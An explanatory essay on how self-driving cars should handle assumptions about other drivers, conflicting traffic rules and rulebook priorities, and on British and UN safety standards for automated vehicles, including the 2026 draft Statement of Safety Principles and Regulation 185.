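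No one can list every assumption. A car on an ordinary road relies on other people not to ram it, throw things at it or move the road signs. It is more practical to take each rule and ask what another driver could do that would make obeying it lead to a crash. For example, the shuttle must stop 3 metres from an obstacle, but if the obstacle is a reversing lorry, its driver could keep going and hit the shuttle.

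MISRA says it would help if each organisation documented its significant assumptions about the others, but considers this improbable because companies compete and guard their intellectual property closely. Contracts between them are also unlikely, since few would think the benefit worth the effort. Where the law requires a safety case, a regulator can at least see the assumptions of every company that submits one, and could notice if two were incompatible.

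### Checking assumptions on the road

A developer can also check assumptions after the cars enter service. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the Department for Transport, includes this in its proposed approval process for low-speed automated vehicles. It recommends collecting data in service to test the assumptions in the safety case, taking remedial action where necessary, and having a process for later changes to the vehicle or service.

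They also distinguish the operational design domain from the *target operating domain*, the specific place where a vehicle will operate. They would not let a company test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then run it in Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much. The same reasoning applies to drivers, who may be used to different gaps and speeds in each place.

HORIBA MIRA recommends counting failures that happen to do no harm. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the developer should record a near miss. A developer could do the same with assumptions about drivers by recording each driver who took more than a second to react, even if there was plenty of room.

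Rare failures take a lot of driving to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that an assumption fails less than once in 100,000 pull-outs, a developer needs about 300,000 pull-outs without a failure. A fleet of 100 taxis that each pull out 50 times a day would reach that number in two months. But if only 1 per cent of them happen at night in the rain, the fleet would need more than 16 years to show the same for wet nights, and people's driving could change considerably in that time.

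The recordings can also be hard to interpret. When a car pulls out 45 metres ahead of a driver doing 30 miles per hour, she doesn't need to brake, so a developer can't learn much about her reaction time from the fact that she doesn't brake within a second. Tighter gaps would be more informative, but a careful car avoids them. Recordings of cars that always wait for 45 metres are therefore little help in judging whether a 25-metre gap is safe, and trying 25 metres to find out would put other people at risk.

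### What the car does when an assumption fails

Some assumptions will fail in service, so the ego vehicle needs a fallback. At the junction, a runtime monitor could check whether the approaching driver starts to brake within one second, as the model predicts. With an initial gap of 25 metres, this check would come too late. After one second, she would be less than 13 metres away and closing at 11.4 metres per second. Even if the ego vehicle then doubled its acceleration from 2 to 4 metres per second squared, she would hit it unless she braked.

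A larger gap makes the fallback useful. If the monitor needs half a second to recognise that the driver behind is not braking, the ego vehicle can still escape by accelerating at 4 metres per second squared, provided the initial gap was at least 31 metres. Its safety then depends on its motor, its tyres, a clear road ahead and her not speeding up, rather than on her reacting. The developer can test the first three much more thoroughly than her reactions. This is worth an extra 6 metres of gap, although the vehicle will have to wait longer in busy traffic.

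Many fallbacks just stop the vehicle, which works only if other people respond properly to a stationary vehicle. Nevada law allowed a complete stop to count as a minimal risk condition when an automated driving system failed. Nothing had failed in the Las Vegas shuttle, but it was already stationary when the lorry hit it, so a fallback that only stopped it would have made no difference. To avoid the lorry, the shuttle would have needed to warn the driver or move out of the way. Reversing would have relied on another assumption, that nobody had pulled up close behind.

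## Exceptions, conflicting rules and the standard of a careful driver

Moving out of another vehicle's way sometimes means breaking a traffic rule. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind the ego vehicle on a narrow road with a solid white line on one side and a kerb on the other. The ego vehicle can hold up the ambulance, cross the line, or put two wheels on the pavement. Even if every rule were specified precisely, the program would still need a way to choose which one to break.

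### Making room for an ambulance

Rule 219 of the Highway Code advises drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while still complying with all traffic signs, and to avoid mounting the kerb. Rule 129 prohibits drivers from crossing a centre line that is solid on their side except for certain purposes, which include passing a stationary vehicle or a slow cyclist but not making room for an ambulance. Rule 145 bans driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency, but does not specify whether somebody else's emergency counts.

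A driver who followed all three rules strictly would carry on until the road widened. That works if there is a lay-by 200 metres ahead, but not in a stationary queue, where most people would probably squeeze over and expect the police to understand. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) gives emergency vehicles as an example of a case where drivers must use their judgement, even if it means breaking a rule.

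Engineers can resolve conflicts between rules by writing exceptions, but ranking the rules by importance is much less work, because one ranking covers every pair. If they wrote exceptions, the ban on crossing the line would need one for letting an ambulance pass. The duty to let ambulances pass would then need exceptions for when a lorry is coming the other way and for when there are people on the pavement. Any two rules might conflict, so engineers would have to check every pair. Fifteen rules make 105 pairs, and 200 make 19,900.

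### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking of this kind in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They used the ranking in self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance and higher scores are worse.

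The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 for staying below 45 kilometres per hour and 1 for exceeding it, a car that has gone over the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues instead score the time spent above the limit, so the car returns to it as soon as it can. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the energy transferred to the human body, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will at least brake.

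The rulebook compares outcomes as follows:

outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y*, there is a more important rule that *x* breaks less

Suppose the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, letting ambulances pass second, and staying behind solid lines third. If an ambulance needs to pass and the oncoming lane is empty, the ego vehicle crosses the line, because the ambulance rule ranks above the line rule. If a lorry is coming, the ego vehicle does not cross, because avoiding collisions ranks highest, so the rulebook needs no separate exception for the lorry.

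A rulebook doesn't have to rank every rule against every other. This may leave some outcomes unranked, and the developer can then choose between them. Censi and colleagues want regulators to set the most important priorities and manufacturers to fill in the rest. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing preference: ranking two unranked rules, merging two equally ranked rules into one score, and adding a new rule at the bottom.

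A new rule about ambulances could not go at the bottom of the ranking, though, because there it would only break ties and could never justify crossing a solid line. Anyone who inserted it higher up would have to recheck what the car does in other situations.

One of their experiments shows how much the ranking matters. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when its planner detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One was in the opposite lane and the other was in the car's own lane, going the wrong way. A crash was unavoidable because the researchers had limited the car's braking. With a single rule that scored the speed of impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the researchers ranked crashes that were the car's fault as worse than crashes that were not, it stayed in its lane and hit the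 wrong-way vehicle. The second ranking avoided blame but led to a faster impact, much as Koopman warned in his criticism of blame-free driving.

NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, arranged in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. In their view, the important priorities should be set in national and global regulations after public debate, not by engineers.

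### When not slowing others means blocking a junction

Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped in the middle of a crossroads without traffic lights, waiting to turn right across the oncoming lane. Nobody can cross from the side roads while it waits. One rule scores the hardest braking it causes, and another scores how long it blocks the junction. Oncoming drivers are travelling at 30 miles per hour and react within a second, and the ego vehicle needs 2.8 seconds to clear their lane.

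| What the ego vehicle does | Braking it causes | Time it blocks the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Goes now, 34 m in front of a driver | 2.3 m/s² | 3 s |
| Waits 6 seconds and goes 36 m in front of a driver | 1.1 m/s² | 9 s |
| Waits 10 seconds and goes 30 m in front of a driver | 4.7 m/s² | 13 s |
| Waits 20 seconds for a clear road | None | 23 s |

None of these choices leads to a collision if the drivers respond as described. Waiting 10 seconds is worse than going now under any ranking, because it causes more braking and more delay. The rulebook does not order the other three choices until somebody ranks the two rules. The ego vehicle waits 20 seconds if the rule against slowing others ranks higher, and goes now if the rule against blocking the junction does.

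The six-second wait wins under neither ranking, although many drivers would probably choose it. In a strict ranking, the smallest improvement on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one. A developer who wants the compromise can combine the two rules into one score by deciding how many seconds of blocking are as bad as 1 metre per second squared of braking. The six-second wait scores best if that number is between about 5 and 12.

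A tolerance, which in effect defines how much slowing is "unreasonable", also works. If the rule about slowing others ranks first and does not count braking below 1.5 metres per second squared, waiting 6 seconds and waiting 20 seconds both score zero on it. The shorter wait is then better under the rule about blocking.

All these braking scores are predictions. In Censi and colleagues' definition, an outcome includes the path of every other road user, so the planner has to forecast those paths before it can score an outcome. Suppose the oncoming drivers take 1.6 seconds to react, which courts consider reasonable according to a point in the Department for Transport's summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence on safety principles. The driver 36 metres away then has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 1.1. That exceeds the tolerance, so the ego vehicle waits for a clear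 road and blocks the junction for 23 seconds, although the rules and their order are unchanged.

### The dispute over writing the code

The complete Digital Highway Code that Koopman and colleagues called for would need priorities and tolerances like these. Some people who might have to write or live with such a code doubt that anyone should attempt it.

Tennant and colleagues, a group of British social scientists, interviewed developers who found the existing rules frustrating. One said that courts often work out who is liable after a crash, but a robotic car needs the answer in advance. The researchers say four overlapping layers govern road behaviour: the laws of physics, legal rules, official advice, and custom. In an earlier survey by one of them, 88 per cent of 8,971 people in 15 countries agreed that driving has unwritten rules.

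They warn that digital code could damage this arrangement by treating a legal duty, a piece of advice and a habit as the same kind of instruction. It could also make rigid the rules that people apply with discretion, such as speed limits, where the police tolerate small excesses, and impose one way of driving on places with different customs. They cite research on strikes in which staff "work to rule", following their contracts to the letter so that nothing gets done, because ordinary work depends on unwritten improvisation.

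Tennant and colleagues also worry that self-driving companies could gain the kind of power over the rules of the road that motoring organisations once had. Those organisations helped to shape the early rules in Britain and the United States, and pedestrians lost much of their freedom to use the street. Some self-driving enthusiasts have already suggested that pedestrians should behave more predictably or carry radio tags that cars can detect. Tennant and colleagues accept that a digital code could bring benefits, such as enforceable minimum distances for passing cyclists, but want the public to debate the trade-offs.

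Developers can avoid some of this damage by labelling legal duties and advice separately, as RoTRA does, and by writing regional versions of a rulebook. Hardening is more difficult to prevent, because any car that pulls out of a junction has to use some threshold. Without a public code, that threshold still exists in the company's software, where nobody outside the company can argue about it. The objection is therefore stronger against letting companies write the rules alone than against writing them in public.

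Nick Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, considered speeding and mounting the pavement, and concluded that neither the existing rules nor a new set written for automated vehicles would be suitable. They would prefer governments, with advice from citizens, to set *ethical goal functions*, which specify how much weight a vehicle should give to different outcomes. Developers would then design driving that scores well on these functions. This is more flexible than a list of exceptions, and it makes the public choice explicit. But citizens would have to answer questions on which few people have a considered view, like the one at the crossroads about how many seconds of delay are as bad as a given amount of braking.

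*How should autonomous vehicles drive?* (Bin-Nun et al., 2022) describes the task as designing a driver, and treats it as a social and policy question as well as a technical one. This seems right, because a company that sets a limit on how much its vehicles may slow other road users is deciding how assertive thousands of identical drivers will be.

In 2018 the Law Commissions asked the public whether developers should program a car to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic moving. They also asked about exceeding the speed limit and edging through a crowd of pedestrians. The forum they later recommended would deal with such questions as they arose. It would be slower than a complete code, but its members could correct an answer that worked badly before it affected hundreds of other rules.

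### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A *rule* fixes in advance what people must do, such as leave a gap of 45 metres. A *standard*, such as driving with reasonable care, requires someone to judge whether a person's conduct was good enough in the circumstances.

Rules are easy to apply and predictable, but they fit unusual cases badly. A fixed gap of 45 metres, for example, is far more than the ego vehicle needs in front of a slow cyclist and far too little in front of a driver doing 50 miles per hour. A standard can fit both cases, but a developer cannot be sure of having met it until somebody has judged the car's behaviour. Under a standard, the car still needs figures such as a minimum gap, but different people choose and check them.

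### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for self-driving vehicles. The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires it to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it does so to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if there is an acceptably low risk that it will commit a traffic infraction, so a vehicle that occasionally breaks a traffic rule can still pass.

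The Act also requires a Statement of Safety Principles. Ministers must frame it so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them. They must have particular regard to it when authorising a vehicle, and must report each year on how the vehicles in service compare with it.

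The Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone, so a competent and careful driver is a higher standard.

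### Ten principles and no numerical target

Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament on 17 June 2026 that the government was consulting on a draft. Under the ten principles in the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026), self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
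2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate

Some people had asked for a numerical standard instead, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department refused, partly because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. It also said that a fair benchmark is difficult to set, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Its other reason was that collision figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

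By a rough calculation, a company's cars would need to drive about 7 million miles without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that they did no worse than the British rate of one reported accident for every 2.4 million miles. Fifty taxis that each drove 100 miles a day would take almost four years to cover that distance. Showing that they matched *careful* drivers would be harder still, because the official figures do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

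Larger fleets can produce such figures. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, that found its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. This is strong evidence about Waymo's cars on the American roads they use. It doesn't show whether another company's new car would be safe on British roads, but it suggests that the case against numerical targets will weaken as fleets grow.

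The department's other reason for choosing behaviours was that people already think about careful driving this way. Members of the public in its workshops talked about anticipating hazards and adjusting speed to the conditions, and seldom mentioned statistics. Some respondents to the call for evidence objected that "careful and competent" is not an objective measure and will mean different things to different people. They pointed out that the courts have not set an absolute standard for careless driving either.

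### Borrowing from driving examiners

Britain and the Netherlands are trying to make the standard more concrete by using driving examiners' methods. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the British driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. Officials will first use the adapted framework to consider applications for commercial pilots, and the department expects it to help with full authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners.

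The British driving test is a sensible place to look for judgement about pulling out. Examiners already mark learners down both for cutting across oncoming traffic and for undue hesitation, the two faults that conflict at the crossroads. They judge each case in context and do not need a figure for braking.

But an examiner can infer less about software than about a person from the same drive. A learner who handles twenty junctions well has probably understood something that will help at the next thousand, whereas a program may handle the same twenty and then fail at one with unusual road markings. An examiner also cannot detect a one-in-100,000 failure in an afternoon's drive. The assessment can show whether a car's ordinary driving is considerate, but evidence about rare events has to come from simulation, the safety case and monitoring in service.

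### United Nations Regulation 185

The international rules take a similar approach. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers driving from motorways to complex city streets and requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must present a safety case, run a safety management system, show that their virtual tests are credible, record data and monitor their vehicles after sale. They must also show that their systems comply with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads (UN News, 2026).

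After the vote in June, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object to the regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and come into force at the end of January 2027.

The co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said it relies more on safety cases, management systems and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. For example, Sidley quotes requirements in the draft of the parallel global version that a system's driving must not cause a collision and that the system must respond to relevant objects and events. A test oracle could not apply either requirement until someone defined "cause" and "relevant".

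The regulation leaves manufacturers to interpret what "careful driver" means. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which they would explain how they define and apply the term (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver, such as the modelled drivers in Regulation 157, or assess it against a list of behaviours. Under a related proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, neither approach would be presumed better. Two manufacturers could then meet the same regulation using definitions of a careful driver that assume different reaction times.

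International officials have since set up something like the forum the Law Commissions wanted. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on implementing the regulation first met on 15 October 2026 to exchange interpretations and recommend amendments. A version of the guidance document dated 13 November went to the World Forum's session later that month.

Numerical measures are also coming back into use for monitoring. European Commission researchers tested whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving in a large set of American recordings. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A regulator could use such measurements to identify a fleet that often drives too close, long before there were enough crashes to count. It might also detect a car that regularly forces others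 to brake, if the data included the vehicles behind that car.

China's testing method divides compliance with traffic rules into 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. Such a detailed list makes assessments more consistent, but writing it meant settling many questions that the British draft leaves to an assessor.

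### Pulling out under the new standard

A standard avoids false precision. An assessor can accept a 34-metre gap on a quiet dry road and reject the same gap in the rain with a bus approaching, without any change to a table of permitted gaps. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a statement by the British technology trade body techUK, supports the choice of behaviours over numerical targets. It also asks for further guidance and for the principles to be applied flexibly and in context.

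But the first draft principle makes the Highway Code relevant again. Rule 133, that a driver changing lane should not make others change speed, is only advice to human drivers. Under the principle, the minister would have to consider a self-driving vehicle's compliance with the Code before authorising it. This is close to the hardening that Tennant and colleagues warned about. The draft illustrates the principle with examples such as speed limits, signs and road markings, but does not specify how much weight advice should have. If an assessor applied Rule 133 literally, a car could fail for changing lane in ordinary rush-hour traffic.

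The principles can also conflict, and the draft does not rank them. A car that crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through does well on the eighth principle but badly on the first. The eighth mentions responding to instructions from the emergency services, but an ambulance driver stuck in traffic can only sound a siren. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also includes interaction with emergency services among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. The Act allows an acceptably low risk of infractions, which probably gives ministers room to authorise a car that sometimes crosses a solid line, but its developer still has to program a priority without knowing whether the assessor will agree.

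Reassuring wording can leave just as much unspecified. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise the seventh principle for asking vehicles to be "considerate around" vulnerable people, which they consider weaker than the careful and competent standard. The phrase is also hard to test, because a car that stops for every cyclist is considerate to them but delays the bus behind it.

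At the crossroads, one assessor might approve of going after six seconds and another might insist on waiting for a clear road, and each could argue that a careful driver would do the same. Publishing these decisions with reasons would help developers learn how much slowing by other drivers assessors accept, much as lawyers learn what "careless" means from earlier cases. To decide well, an assessor would also need to know what reaction time the developer had assumed for the oncoming driver, since the braking in the six-second case more than doubles if that driver takes 1.6 seconds to react instead of one.

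The tenth principle affects where that figure comes from, because it says that human data used to judge whether a vehicle travels safely should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and law-abiding. That makes sense for setting the standard the ego vehicle has to meet. But if a developer used the same data to predict what drivers approaching on the main road will do, the data would leave out distracted drivers, such as someone looking at her phone.

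The statement is not yet final. In autumn 2026, techUK reported that the department would now analyse the responses, that Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect, and that a further consultation on the wider regulatory framework was due around the turn of the year.
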